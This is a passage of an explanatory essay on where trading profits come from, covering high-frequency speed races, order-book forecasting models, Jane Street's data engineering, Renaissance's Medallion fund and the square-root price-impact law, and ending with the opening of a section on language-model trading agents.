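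The finding about spreads is sound, but it concerns automation in general. Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic trading made markets much cheaper to use, mostly before the late 2000s. Spreads can be far narrower than they were in the 1990s and still be a fifth wider than they need to be. High-frequency traders include both computers that quote prices all day and computers that snipe stale quotes, and several of the leading London firms did some of each. Studies that don't separate the two activities therefore can't settle the argument.

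### What the winner has to know

Firm A needed one price and a rule. The price was that of the future in Chicago, and the rule might be:

buy if (rise in the future ÷ 10) > (offer price − midpoint before the rise) + costs

In the example, 5 cents is more than 1 cent plus a small fee, so the firm buys. The rule uses no information about the 500 companies or why the future rose. Even with an excellent model of what all 500 are worth, the market maker would still lose the $40, so step 3 of the opening argument, that the trader who lacks a fact loses to the trader who has it, fails here.

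Aquilina and colleagues couldn't see which signal set off each race, so we can only infer that most London races followed rules this simple. In about 86% of the races, the share's own best quotes had not moved in the preceding 100 microseconds, which points to a signal from elsewhere, such as an index future or the same share on another venue. In most of the rest, somebody had just posted an unusually attractive quote. The losing races suggest that some firms use rougher signals, perhaps several at once, but a weighted sum of a few prices still draws on a narrow range of information.

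Races between fast traders leave no time for elaborate computation. A large language model needs far longer than 10 microseconds to produce a single word. A more capable system could help beforehand by designing faster chips or searching for pairs of prices that move together. This work takes substantial knowledge of electronics, radio and exchange software, but very little knowledge of the economy.

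Extra money doesn't help either, because Firm A could not have bought more than the 1,000 shares on offer. A superhuman trader that won every race in the world's share markets would collect the whole prize, some billions of dollars a year, and could then grow only by finding other trades. It might find some in the same shares, since a share's order book also helps to predict its price over periods longer than a race.

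However, the future in Chicago may have moved because somebody had read an inflation report, or thought harder than others about an old one, and bought. The racers only carried the price change to New Jersey, so they need other people to keep learning things. The London figures are consistent with this. Race profits across the 350 companies rose with market volatility, and ranged from about £82,000 on the quietest day to £272,000 on the busiest.

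## Predicting the next minutes from the order book

The winner of a speed race uses one price and a rule, and its advantage lasts for microseconds. A trader predicting a price a few seconds or minutes ahead has time to use more information, much of it in the exchange's own records. These list every new order, cancellation and trade, but contain nothing about the company's products, its rivals or the weather. If these records were enough for large profits, a superhuman trader could be almost as narrow as a chess engine.

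### Adding up the orders

Prices tend to rise when buyers are keener than sellers. In the order book, new buyers may queue at the best price, sellers may withdraw their offers, or impatient buyers may use those offers up. *The price impact of order book events* (Cont, Kukanov and Stoikov, 2010) combines these changes into one number, the order-flow imbalance (OFI), which is the net number of shares added to the best offers to buy minus the net number added to the best offers to sell.

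Suppose orders for 500 shares are waiting at each price on both sides of the book, and the following happens within ten seconds.

| Change in the shares waiting at the best price | Offers to buy | Offers to sell |
|---|---|---|
| New offers | +800 | +200 |
| Cancelled offers | −100 | −100 |
| Offers used up by trades | −300 | −700 |
| Net change | +400 | −600 |

The imbalance is 400 − (−600) = 1,000 shares. In a simplified book with D shares at every price, Cont and colleagues showed that, apart from rounding,

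price change in ticks = OFI ÷ (2 × D)

With D at 500, that is one tick, or one cent for most American shares. The 2 is there because the price here is the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers, which moves half a tick when one side moves one tick.

A trader who watched only the trades would have seen 700 shares bought and 300 sold, an imbalance of 400. That leaves out new bids for 800 shares, which also pushed the price up.

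Real order books are less tidy, so Cont and colleagues fitted

price change = β × OFI + ε

to 50 companies picked at random from the S&P 500, using every change in the best quotes in April 2010. They measured both quantities over ten-second intervals and estimated β afresh for each half-hour. On average, OFI accounted for 65% of the variation in price. The imbalance of trades alone accounted for 32%, and adding it to OFI raised the 65% only to 67%. Quotes changed about 40 times for every trade, so it makes sense that they contained more information.

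The coefficient β is close to inversely proportional to the number of shares waiting, as in the simplified book. Bank of America had about 80 times as many shares at its best quotes as the oil-services company Schlumberger, and the same imbalance moved Schlumberger's price roughly 100 times as far. Fewer shares are also waiting just after the market opens, when an order moves the price about five times as far as it does near the close.

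Part of the 65% follows almost by definition, because a purchase that uses up the last share at the best price adds to the imbalance and moves the price at the same moment. Cont and colleagues still got between 35% and 60% on a subsample of the stocks when they left out the orders that themselves moved the price.

The equation also leaves out traders' reasons for buying. If a frost makes traders buy orange juice futures, the frost affects the price through their orders, and OFI includes that effect. The records therefore summarize what other traders have learned about the world. A trader who reads them well doesn't need to know about the frost, but can only respond after someone who does know has started to trade.

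### From explanation to forecast

The 65% figure is for orders and prices in the same ten seconds. Nobody can trade on it, because by the time a trader has counted the orders, the price has already moved. To make money, the trader has to use one period's orders to predict the next period's price.

That works much less well. *Fine-Tuning an Order-Flow Foundation Model for Sub-Second Forecasting* (Shabashev, 2026) tested it on Bitcoin trading against the dollar. The imbalance at the best quotes had a correlation of 0.07 with the price change over the next 0.2 seconds, and none with the change over the next second. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation that the forecast accounts for, here about 0.5%. Counting orders at the ten best prices on each side raised the correlation to 0.23 and the share to about 5%.

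At longer horizons, total order imbalance fails to predict returns. *Trade Co-occurrence, Trade Flow Decomposition, and Conditional Order Imbalance in Equity Markets* (2022) related each share's order imbalance to its return the next day and found an average effect of about zero. Two opposite effects had cancelled out. An excess of buying among trades that happened on their own went with higher returns the next day, while an excess among trades that happened close to others went with lower ones.

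The recent past of an order book should help a little in predicting the next few minutes. When the queue of buyers is long and the queue of sellers is short, the next few trades are more likely to exhaust the sellers. Big investors also split their orders. A pension fund that wants a million shares will buy them in small pieces over hours, so buying now makes buying a minute from now more likely. But other traders know this and try to buy before the fund does, so part of the price change happens earlier.

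The relation between the queues and the next price move is also nonlinear, which limits how well a linear equation can predict the move. A neural network can learn nonlinear relations and the effect of one quantity on another, but it needs a lot of data, and a single share provides only a limited amount.

### One network for every share

Traders and economists used to fit a separate model to each share's recent past, assuming that Microsoft's history would be little help in predicting a small drug company's share price. In *Universal features of price formation in financial markets*, Sirignano and Cont (2018) tested this assumption on about 1,000 companies listed on NASDAQ, an American exchange.

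They used a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier steps. At each step the network received the current state of the order book and predicted whether the midpoint would next move up or down. These moves came 1.7 seconds apart on average. Random guessing would be right half the time, and with millions of predictions per test, even one percentage point above that is far more than luck could produce.

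In most cases, networks trained on a single share were right 5 to 10 percentage points more often than linear models of the same share. Sirignano and Cont then trained one network on the pooled records of nearly 500 shares, and it did better than the single-share networks.

The researchers trained a network on 464 shares from January 2014 to May 2015 and tested it on 25 others from June to August 2015. For each of the 25, it was more accurate than a network trained only on that share, by 1.45 percentage points on average. A network whose training also included the 25 shares was only 0.15 points more accurate. Once a network had trained on hundreds of other shares, adding a share's own history barely improved predictions of its next move.

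One reason is the quantity of data. Sirignano and Cont estimate that a year of the pooled records contains about as much data as 500 years of one share's, and the pooled network had its biggest advantage on the shares with the least data of their own. Variety probably helped too, because the pooled network was trained on sudden crashes in some shares that a model trained on a single share would have no examples of if that share had never crashed.

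The relation was also stable over time. The same network, without retraining, was about as accurate in early 2017 as in the summer of 2015. In a separate test on 50 shares, training on 19 months of data gave accuracy 7.2 points higher than training on only the most recent month, and 1.6 points higher than using the most recent six months. This doesn't contradict McLean and Pontiff's finding that trading patterns lose more than half their return after publication, because Sirignano and Cont measured accuracy, not profit. A short queue of sellers will run out sooner than a long one however many traders know it, so competition may have removed the profit without making the prediction less accurate.

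The network's training covered hundreds of companies but only one subject, their order books, so it learned nothing about what any of the companies does. Sirignano and Cont also tried sorting the shares into categories before training, but this didn't improve the results.

Later models cover a much wider range of markets. In *TradeFM*, Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues (2026) turned each order or cancellation into one of 16,384 tokens, much as a language model turns text into pieces of words. Each token combines the kind of event, the side of the market, the price, the size and the time since the last event. Prices are recorded as a percentage distance from the current price, so a $5 share and a $500 share look alike. The researchers trained a 524-million-parameter network on more than 9,000 American shares to predict the next token. It also predicted orders in Japan and China, where it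 had not been trained, with what they call moderate degradation. This is evidence about how orders arrive, but they didn't test whether the network forecasts prices.

The variety of the training data may matter more than its quantity. Acero (2026), in *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?*, trained similar networks on simulated markets, where the true rules were known. Extra data and bigger networks soon stopped helping, and success in unfamiliar markets depended on how many different kinds of market the training had included. Networks with this general training also did better than networks trained from scratch when both were tested on real NASDAQ records of shares they had not seen.

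Shabashev trained a network of 300 million parameters on orders from 73 series of cryptocurrency trading, then adjusted it to forecast the price of Bitcoin. Its forecasts for the next 0.2 seconds had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual price changes. Gradient boosting, a standard method that adds up many small decision trees, reached 0.39 with hand-made measures of the order book, and a smaller network without the initial training reached 0.19. Without further adjustment, the Bitcoin network also forecast the prices of Ether and Solana better than their own order-book imbalances did.

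Shabashev's measure of price gives weight to the length of the queues, so the network might have been forecasting queues rather than price changes. When he checked the network against the ordinary midpoint, the correlation rose to 0.52. The midpoint didn't change in about three-quarters of the 0.2-second periods, but when it did, the network predicted the direction correctly 82% of the time. The network also kept its advantage over gradient boosting in four later test periods, up to 12 days after it was last adjusted. These results come from one cryptocurrency exchange in one month, so they are weaker evidence than Sirignano and Cont's of how shares behave.

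### What a small forecast is worth

A forecast with a correlation of 0.44 over 0.2 seconds can predict only a small move, because the price changes little in that time. If Bitcoin's volatility is 50% a year and its price moves roughly at random, a typical change over one second is about 0.9 basis points, and the change grows with the square root of time. Multiplying the typical change by the correlation gives the typical size of the move that the forecast can predict. The first three rows use Shabashev's network. At 30 seconds the network could no longer predict the price, so the last row uses the plain imbalance between the queues, which had a correlation of 0.13.

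| Horizon | Correlation | Typical price change | Typical predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 0.44 | 0.4 basis points | 0.18 basis points |
| 1 second | 0.39 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 5 seconds | 0.24 | 2.0 | 0.48 |
| 30 seconds | 0.13 | 4.9 | 0.63 |

Forecasts get worse at longer horizons, but price moves grow faster than forecast quality falls, so the poor forecast in the last row is worth more than three times as much as the good one in the first. This gives firms a reason to work on horizons of minutes and hours, even though their models look weak there.

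None of these moves is large enough by itself to cover the cost of a trade. The median spread in Shabashev's reconstruction of the Bitcoin order book was 1.84 basis points. A trader who buys at the higher price and sells at the lower one pays that whole spread, plus fees, for a predicted gain of a fraction of a basis point. Shabashev suggests using the predictions instead to help a trader who has to buy anyway choose a better moment, or to help a market maker adjust its quotes.

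The market maker in the first section's example needed a spread of four cents because one customer in fifty cost it $98. Informed customers often leave traces before they have finished buying. If an order-flow forecast let the market maker avoid one such loss in ten, its average loss would fall to $88.20 and it could break even with a spread of 3.6 cents. It could then take customers from its rivals by offering better prices.

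The profit per trade is still tiny, so the business depends on volume. A firm that keeps one basis point of everything it trades has to trade $10 trillion a year, or about $40 billion every trading day, to earn $1 billion. Hardly any single share trades that much in a day, so the firm must be active in thousands of markets. A network that works on shares it was not trained on is therefore valuable, because the firm can use it on a newly listed company from the first day.

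### A better forecast or a faster one

A larger network usually forecasts better but takes longer to compute. Shabashev's results allow a rough estimate of how much the delay matters. The network's forecasts lost 60% to 80% of their correlation when the period they were tested on started one full horizon late. If a 0.2-second forecast loses 70% at a steady rate, its correlation falls by about 0.0015 for each millisecond of delay. The network's correlation was 0.05 higher than that of gradient boosting, so the simpler method would be as good if the network took about 30 milliseconds longer to compute.

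If five-second forecasts fade in the same proportion, however, a delay of 30 milliseconds loses about 0.001, which hardly matters. A firm can therefore lose every speed race and still earn money from better forecasts a few seconds ahead. But it can't ignore speed altogether, because its own quotes go out of date and faster firms will trade against them.

Automated trading firms such as Hudson River Trading in New York must choose between accuracy and speed with each model they build. XTX Markets, a London firm, leans towards accuracy and says it competes on the quality of its forecasts rather than speed.

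Jane Street does some of each. Mannes recalled on Signals and Threads that when he was a new trader there, the firm was bringing in trading systems about a hundred times faster than its old ones, though still slower than the fastest in the industry. His job was to work out where the extra speed earned money. Minsky added that the firm runs its own data centres partly to have its computers near the exchanges, and partly to use FPGAs, chips whose circuits an engineer can rearrange for a single task. An FPGA with a simple rule built into it can react in around 100 nanoseconds. That is enough time for a comparison or a short sum, but far too little to run a network with 300 million parameters.

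Neural networks that have to answer quickly fall between those chips and slow, deliberate research. Signals and Threads' *The Uncertain Art of Accelerating ML Models* (2024) features Sylvain Gugger, an engineer who helps Jane Street's traders speed up their models. It lists the need for very fast computation and the awkward size and shape of market data among the particular difficulties of machine learning in trading.

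In Young Cho, who helps lead Jane Street's machine-learning research, said in the Signals and Threads episode *Finding Signal in the Noise* (2025) that she would use a linear regression for a handful of examples collected by hand, because a flexible model would fit accidental patterns. As the number of inputs grows and their effects start to depend on one another, she would move to more complex methods, including deep neural networks. This approach differs from using a single general model for all the firm's trading.

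### Buying data from outside the exchange

Jane Street began as a market maker, and its staff still call almost any data that doesn't come from an exchange "alternative". That includes the accounts that companies file with the American regulator, which most investors would call the most traditional source of all.

For a long time the firm handled such data casually. Mannes said that whoever was free on a trading desk would load a new dataset and leave it somewhere on a shared drive, and that the result was perhaps 60% as good as it could have been. The firm hired its first data engineer in 2023. By September 2026 it had "20 something" and wanted more. That count excludes the people who search for datasets and the software engineers who build the tools.

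The growth suggests that the data paid for itself. Mannes explained that when his team cleaned up a dataset that was basic but annoying to use, traders could detect effects in it that they had missed before. He was speaking partly to attract recruits, and he gave no profit figures. Still, a firm that already has excellent exchange data would be unlikely to keep adding engineers for several years if the extra data earned nothing.

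Much of their work is deciding what a record refers to. Some companies come in pairs that have separate legal identities and shares but the same management, and an agreement makes the two economically equivalent. If a dataset mentions only one of them, somebody has to decide whether its figures apply to both. Other companies change their financial year, so this spring's quarter doesn't match last spring's. An order book raises hardly any such questions, because the exchange defines what each message means.

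Mannes says better models have made this work more valuable because they extract more from good data and also exploit errors in bad data more effectively. Look-ahead bias is one such error. For example, a language model used to assess Enron's old accounts was probably trained on text saying the company collapsed.

Minsky thinks that people remain essential here for now. AI tools can produce an analysis quickly, so the slow step is judging whether it is right, which he called "a very critically human part" of the work. The same applies to days without precedent, such as the one in April 2020 when oil settled below zero and someone had to decide what to do.

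### What the wider data adds

A firm that is already good at reading order books gains little from outside data over the next few seconds. Suppose its order-book forecast has a correlation of 0.13 with the price change over 30 seconds, as in the table, and that a dataset on card payments supplies an independent forecast with a correlation of 0.05. Independent forecasts combine by adding their squares:

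√(0.13² + 0.05²) = 0.139

The improvement is about 7%. Over a day or more, the plain order imbalance forecasts almost nothing, so a signal from card payments with a correlation of 0.05 would provide nearly the whole forecast. The card data would let the firm forecast further ahead and hold positions for days. As the table of Bitcoin forecasts showed, even a weak forecast of a large move can be worth more than a strong forecast of a small one.

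A market maker can also profit from forecasts that are too small for an ordinary fund to use. Suppose a dataset predicts that a share will rise 3 basis points over the day, and the spread is 4 basis points. A fund that buys and later sells pays the spread and loses 1 basis point. A market maker already trades the share with customers all day, so it can raise its quotes slightly, buy a little more than it sells, and hold the extra shares while the price rises, without paying the spread to acquire them. The dataset is therefore worth more to the market maker, which can outbid the fund for it. This may be partly why a firm with the best narrow data also buys wide data.

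The third gain is protection against misreading the order book. Cho gave the example of a pension fund that adjusts its holdings every quarter. When the fund keeps buying shares on an anonymous exchange, the market maker selling them can't tell what the buyer knows, so it raises its price. If it knows that the buyer is a pension fund following its usual routine, it can charge less and both sides do better. Jane Street has dealt directly with such clients since about 2013, and it can estimate their needs from the holdings that large investors have to publish each quarter.

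Here the outside fact changes what the orders mean. Heavy buying should raise the market maker's estimate of the share's value much more if the buyer has discovered a contract than if the buyer is the pension fund. Adding up separate forecasts can't express that, just as it couldn't for the copper stocks and the port strike in the first section. Step 4 of the opening argument, that one model has to hold related facts together, therefore applies to a market maker's everyday business as well as to a crisis such as the one in oil.

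In this case, however, a small model could satisfy step 4 with one extra input that marks the type of customer. Broad knowledge was needed to realise that the type of customer matters and to work out from public filings who is likely to trade and when. People at Jane Street do that part, with software to help them. A trading agent that had to do it alone would need to know what a pension fund is, why it trades every quarter and where to find its filings, and it couldn't learn all of this from an order book.

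## The Medallion fund and the limit on size

An order-book forecast is worth little after a few minutes. Medallion, the most profitable hedge fund on record, mostly trades over days, long enough for plenty of news to arrive. Jim Simons, a mathematician and former codebreaker, started the fund in 1988 at his Long Island firm, Renaissance Technologies. Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) puts its average return from 1988 to 2018 at 66% a year before fees and 39% after them. The Economist's review of the book, *A life's rich tapestry*, gives the fund's total trading profit as $100 billion, most of which went to the firm's own employees.

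No fund could keep reinvesting its profits at that rate. Bradford Cornell, a finance professor, calculated in *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* (2020) that $100 growing at the fund's returns before fees for those 31 years would have become $398.7 million. At the same rate, $1 million would have become about $4 trillion. Renaissance keeps the fund at around $10 billion and pays out the profits. According to The Wealth Advisor's *Renaissance Suffers $11 Billion Exodus*, Simons removed the last outside investors in 2005 after finding that returns began to fall once the fund grew past a certain size. At a 66% return on $10 billion, Medallion would earn about $6.6 billion a year, more than Aquilina and colleagues' estimate for all the speed races in the world's share markets.

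### How good the evidence is

Renaissance doesn't publish Medallion's results. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund "Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit," Professor Claims* credits Zuckerman's book with making the yearly figures public. Cornell used the same figures and the Economist was reviewing the book, so neither independently confirms Zuckerman's numbers. The blog Of Dollars and Data gives slightly lower averages for 1988 to 2021, 62% before fees and 37% after. Part of the difference arises because a compound average is lower than a simple one whenever returns vary. Cornell's compound figure was 63.3%.

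A tax dispute gives a rough outside check on Zuckerman's total. Medallion had traded through option contracts with banks, which it held for more than a year, and its investors paid the lower tax rate for long-term gains. The US tax authority argued that the profits came from rapid trading and should be taxed at the higher short-term rate. In 2021 Simons and other executives agreed to pay up to $7 billion in taxes and penalties. If the two rates differed by 20 percentage points and the whole sum were tax, the disputed profits would have been $35 billion. Some of the $7 billion must be penalties, so the true figure is lower, but it is still roughly consistent with Zuckerman's total. The dispute also supports the claim that the fund held its positions only briefly.

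Cornell took the record as evidence against the efficient market hypothesis. High returns can compensate investors for risk, but he found that Medallion's beta was negative, so the fund tended to do better when the market did worse. Investors usually accept a lower return from such a fund because it protects them when their other holdings fall.

Grossman and Stiglitz's explanation, that traders earn back what they spend on information, doesn't account for Medallion's returns either. The gap between the 66% return before fees and the 39% return after fees is 27 points, or $2.7 billion a year on $10 billion. That is $9 million for each of the firm's roughly 300 people, and the fund's owners still earned 39% on top. The model assumes that any trader can buy the signal at the same cost, which seems to be false here because other traders couldn't buy Renaissance's research.

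### Being right slightly more than half the time

Leonard Baum, one of Simons's first recruits, had helped invent a method for inferring a hidden sequence from the data it produces, such as the words spoken in a recording. Simons wanted to apply the method to currency prices. James Ax, an algebraist, extended the models to commodity futures, and the fund grew out of his work. By April 1989 the fund was down about 30% from its peak. Ax wanted to keep trading, but Simons overruled him and Ax left. The Berkeley mathematician Elwyn Berlekamp then spent six months rebuilding the system with colleagues.

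In Zuckerman's account, the important change was holding positions for a much shorter time. The fund gained 55.9% after fees in 1990. He reports that it later held thousands of positions at once, typically for anywhere from a day or two to a week or two. He quotes Robert Mercer, who later ran the firm with Peter Brown, as saying that the fund was right 50.75% of the time.

That is enough if the fund trades often. Suppose it wins a dollar on 50.75% of its trades and loses a dollar on the rest, for an average gain of 1.5 cents a trade. Over 1,000 independent trades it expects to gain $15, but luck typically moves the total by about $32, so the chance of a loss is about one in three. Over 100,000 trades it expects to gain $1,500, give or take $316, and the chance of a loss is about one in a million. A fund that holds each position for six months takes 125 times as long to make the same number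 of trades as one that holds for a day.

Real trades aren't independent, since a crash hits many positions together. A fund with thousands of positions may be making only a few dozen independent bets, and being right on 50.75% of them would leave it quite exposed to luck. Short holding periods still help, because a trader who closes a position tomorrow can make a fresh forecast the day after.

The range of information behind Medallion's forecasts is the hardest thing to establish. Renaissance hired mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists, and avoided people with Wall Street experience. Brown and Mercer joined in 1993 from IBM, where they had worked on getting computers to process language. The fund was much smaller in the early 1990s, and its gains then seem to have come mostly from patterns in past prices. Zuckerman reports that the firm later collected company accounts, executives'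 trades in their own companies' shares, news stories and government statistics, and tested whatever it could turn into numbers. He doesn't show how much of the profit came from this data. Medallion is therefore good evidence that a trader can begin with prices alone, but it provides little evidence that a $10 billion fund can keep earning such returns that way.

One detail in Zuckerman's account bears on step 4 of the opening argument, the claim that one model has to hold related facts together. Henry Laufer, a mathematician at the firm, chose to build a single trading model for all of Medallion's markets instead of one for each. It could learn from all the price records at once, much like the pooled network that Sirignano and Cont later trained. Such a model doesn't need information about why a frost in Florida and a drought in Brazil both affect orange juice prices.

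### The funds that outsiders can buy

Renaissance launched the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF) for outside investors in July 2005, the same year it removed the last of them from Medallion. RIEF trades shares and holds more long positions than short ones. Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Suffers Huge Losses in October* describes its aim as beating the S&P 500 with a beta of 0.4 or less, using about $2.50 of positions for each dollar of capital. The Institutional Diversified Alpha fund (RIDA) followed in 2012. YCharts, a financial data service, lists RIDA's aim as exploiting "long-term market inefficiencies" with volatility of 8% to 16% a year.

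Medallion gained 76% in 2020, according to one of the fund's investors cited in Institutional Investor's *Renaissance's Medallion Fund Surged 76% in 2020*. RIEF lost 19% and RIDA lost 32% that year, according to investor letters cited in BNN Bloomberg's *Renaissance clients pull out after firm's rotten run of results*. Clients withdrew or asked to withdraw a net $5.4 billion from December 2020 through February 2021.

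Renaissance told clients that its funds had too little protection against falling prices in March 2020 and too much during the recovery, because the models had overcompensated. In an invented example, the market falls 30% and then rises 50%, ending 5% above where it started. A fund with a steady beta of 0.3 loses 9%, then gains 15%, and ends up about 5% ahead. A fund whose beta is 0.6 on the way down and zero on the way up loses 18% and recovers none of it. A year of good share picking might not make up for those two badly timed decisions.

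RIDA's 32% loss was also far larger than its volatility target implied. The loss was two standard deviations below zero at the top of the target range, 16% a year, and four at the bottom.

Some observers were suspicious that the employees' money did so much better than the clients'. Zuckerman told Institutional Investor that Medallion's short holding periods could explain the gap. He said that he had never seen evidence of anything nefarious, and that neither had the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose staff spent two years in Renaissance's offices after Bernard Madoff's fraud came to light. The comparison between the funds is still loose. It is better than comparing funds from unrelated firms, because Renaissance ran them all, but Renaissance could have reserved its best forecasts for Medallion, and the funds borrowed different amounts.

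The outside funds have since had another violent swing.

| Period | RIEF | RIDA |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −19% | −32% |
| January to October 2025 | −7.5% | −10.3% |
| January to July 2026 | +4.5% | +14% |
| January to October 2026 | +12.3% | +22.4% |

The 2025 losses came in October, when RIEF fell 14.39% and RIDA fell 15.6%. RIDA's fall was more than three times its typical monthly movement, even at the top of its volatility range. Taub (2025) reported in *Renaissance's Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November* that RIEF then gained 12.65%, leaving it up 2.34% for the year. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because a fund that is down 7.5% and gains 12.65% should be up 4.2%. October's number may have been provisional. Journalists get most of these results from databases and unnamed people, so an error of a point or two is unsurprising.

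The 2026 results were uneven too. News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026) reports that RIEF gained 9.2% in July after losing money in the first half of the year. Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses* reports that it gained another 6% in October, while many computer-driven funds lost about 1%. Neither report gives a figure for Medallion, so they can't show whether the 2020 gap has lasted.

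### What a large order does to the price

Splitting a large order into small pieces doesn't stop it from moving the price. The price impact of the whole order turns out to follow a simple rule, which traders call the square-root law:

impact ≈ Y × σ × √(Q ÷ V)

Q is the size of the whole order, V is the value of the share's daily trading, σ is the share's daily volatility, and Y is a number close to 1. For a share with 2% volatility and $1 billion of daily trading, a $10 million order moves the price by about 20 basis points, and a $40 million order moves it by about 40. Quadrupling the order doubles the impact, so the total cost, which is size times impact, rises eightfold, from $20,000 to $160,000.

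The previous section's simplified order book had the same number of shares at every price, so the price moved in proportion to the size of the order. The price moves roughly with the square root of the order size if the number of shares available grows with distance from the current price. Suppose sellers are willing to sell 100 shares one tick up, 200 two ticks up, 300 three ticks up and so on. Buying through ten ticks takes 5,500 shares and buying through twenty takes 21,000, so nearly four times as many shares move the price only twice as far. Most of these sellers would not appear in the visible book, because they place their offers only when the price gets near them.

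Researchers had argued for years over whether the square root holds everywhere or the exponent differs from share to share. Most of their data came from particular hedge funds, which may not trade like everyone else. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used records of every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They treated one trader's unbroken run of purchases or of sales as a single large order, and for each share they fitted impact to a power of order size. An upgrade to the exchange's system split the data in two, which gave them 2,299 samples.

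The average exponent was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071 across the samples. To check whether this spread reflected real differences between shares, they simulated prices that followed the square root exactly and ran the same estimate on them. The simulation gave the same average, with a standard deviation of 0.062. So the small shortfall from 0.5 probably comes from the estimation method, and nearly all the variation between shares is noise. Two competing theories had predicted that the exponent should depend on how order sizes vary in each share, but the Tokyo records showed no such relation.

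The value of Y is less settled. It averaged 0.842 across shares, but 1.501 when Sato and Kanazawa measured it trader by trader. Their data come from one country, and their method can misjudge where a trader's order begins and ends, because a fund may pause or sell a little while making a large purchase.

### Ten times the edge, a thousand times the profit

The law sets a best size for every trade. If a trader expects a share to rise by e, the profit before other costs is

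profit = Q × (e − Y × σ × √(Q ÷ V))

A larger order earns e on more shares, but raises the price of all of them. Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero gives

e = (3/2) × Y × σ × √(Q ÷ V)

so the best order is the one whose impact uses up exactly two-thirds of the edge. Solving for Q, and then keeping the remaining third as profit, gives

best order = V × (2e ÷ 3Yσ)²

profit = (4/27) × V × e³ ÷ (Yσ)²

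The best order grows with the square of the edge, and the trader keeps a third of the edge on each dollar, so profit grows with its cube. With Y at 1, volatility at 2% and $1 billion of daily trading, the sums are:

| Edge | Best order | Profit | Trades needed to match one with a 100-point edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 basis points | $278,000 | $46 | 8,000 |
| 10 | $1.1 million | $370 | 1,000 |
| 20 | $4.4 million | $3,000 | 125 |
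| 50 | $28 million | $46,000 | 8 |
| 100 | $111 million | $370,000 | 1 |

Profit grows with the cube of the edge only if the impact exponent is one-half. If impact grows with Q to the power δ, profit grows with e to the power 1 + 1/δ. Ten times the edge would bring 464 times the profit if δ were 0.6, and more than 3,000 times if it were 0.4, so the precision of Sato and Kanazawa's estimate matters to anyone planning a large fund. The value of Y changes the dollar amounts but not the cubic relationship. The 10-point trade would earn about $520 with Sato and Kanazawa's average Y of 0.842, and about $160 with a Y of 1.501.

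The formula overstates the cost of buying because it applies the full price impact to every share, although the early pieces of the order cost less than the last ones. It also ignores the cost of selling afterwards, which is an error in the opposite direction. Spreads and fees are left out too, and they matter more when the edge is small. If they come to 5 basis points, a 10-point edge shrinks to 5 and the profit falls by seven-eighths, from $370 to $46. The same cost reduces the profit from a 100-point edge by only 14%.

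Small edges can still earn more in total because they occur so often. A chance to earn 1% on a share might come four times a year, with each quarter's results. To match those four trades with 10-point edges, a trader needs 4,000 a year, or 16 every trading day. Finding one a day in each of 16 shares is easier than finding 16 in one share, where orders only 24 minutes apart would be affected by one another's price impact. A firm that found one a day in each of 1,000 such shares would make about $93 million a year, though few markets have 1,000 shares that trade $1 billion a day.

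The short trades also return more on the money they use. A trade with an edge of 10 basis points that lasts a day keeps a third of that edge, 3.3 basis points, and a fund can repeat it 250 times a year for a return of about 8% without borrowing. A trade with an edge of 100 basis points that lasts a month keeps 33 basis points, and twelve of those return 4%. But the monthly trade uses $111 million at a time and the daily one uses $1.1 million. This is roughly the contrast between Medallion and RIEF. A fund with few clients and little capital will prefer the daily trades, while one that wants to manage tens of billions of dollars for clients has to use the monthly ones.

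On these figures, Medallion can't have made its profits from 10-point edges alone. To make $6.6 billion a year at 3.3 basis points, it would have had to open about $79 billion of positions every trading day. With 30-point edges it would need about $26 billion a day, which is more plausible for a $10 billion fund that borrowed heavily. This estimate is rough because the fund trades futures and currencies as well as shares, and some of those markets trade far more than $1 billion a day.

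The formula also explains why Renaissance pays out Medallion's profits. Suppose a fund makes every trade at its most profitable size, gains 66% in a year and reinvests all of it in the same trades. Its orders would be 66% larger, and their impact would use up 86% of the edge instead of 67%. Its dollar profit the next year would be 30% lower. If the fund doubled its orders, its profit would fall by two-thirds.

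A rival who learns the same forecast reduces profits in the same way, because the price responds to the two orders together. If two funds each buy $1.1 million on one 10-point edge, each earns about $64 instead of $370. Renaissance makes its researchers sign agreements not to compete or disclose what they know, and has enforced them. In 2003 it sued the hedge fund Millennium, which had hired two of its former researchers, Pavel Volfbeyn and Alexander Belopolsky. Four years later Millennium agreed to dismiss them and pay Renaissance $20 million. By then the two men had reportedly made $100 million for Millennium.

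## Language models that trade on their own

Renaissance protects its forecasts with contracts and lawsuits, whereas a general-purpose language model's knowledge is very broad and on sale to anyone. Its training text covers oil storage, frost damage, sanctions, pension funds and Oracle's competitors, so it has some knowledge of more subjects than any trader. If broad knowledge is enough to make money, such a model should be able to trade at a profit. Since 2025, researchers have tested this with real money, simulated money in live markets, and records of past years.

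### From a prompt to an order

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes the usual design as a loop. A program collects prices and news, adds notes from earlier decisions, and asks the model what to do. It then sends the model's orders to a broker or a simulator and records the outcome for next time.

The agents in Wang's *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) are a simple example. After every fifth trading day, a program sends the model a prompt in three parts. The first describes the market, including its trend and expected volatility. The second lists the account's cash and holdings. The third covers 56 large American companies, with each share's recent returns, its distance from its high for the year and up to three headlines from the past 72 hours. The model replies with a list of orders, or an empty list to make no trades. The program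 fills the orders at the next morning's opening price and deducts trading costs.

The model doesn't change between decisions, so it can learn from its own trades only through what the program puts in the prompt. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) pastes in the prices, news and holdings of recent days. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents a store of notes to search and add to. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 searched its store 332 times in a month but saved only one note. Having a store raised the returns of two models and lowered those of three, compared with matching accounts that had none, so it's hard to say that it helped.

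### Testing with hindsight

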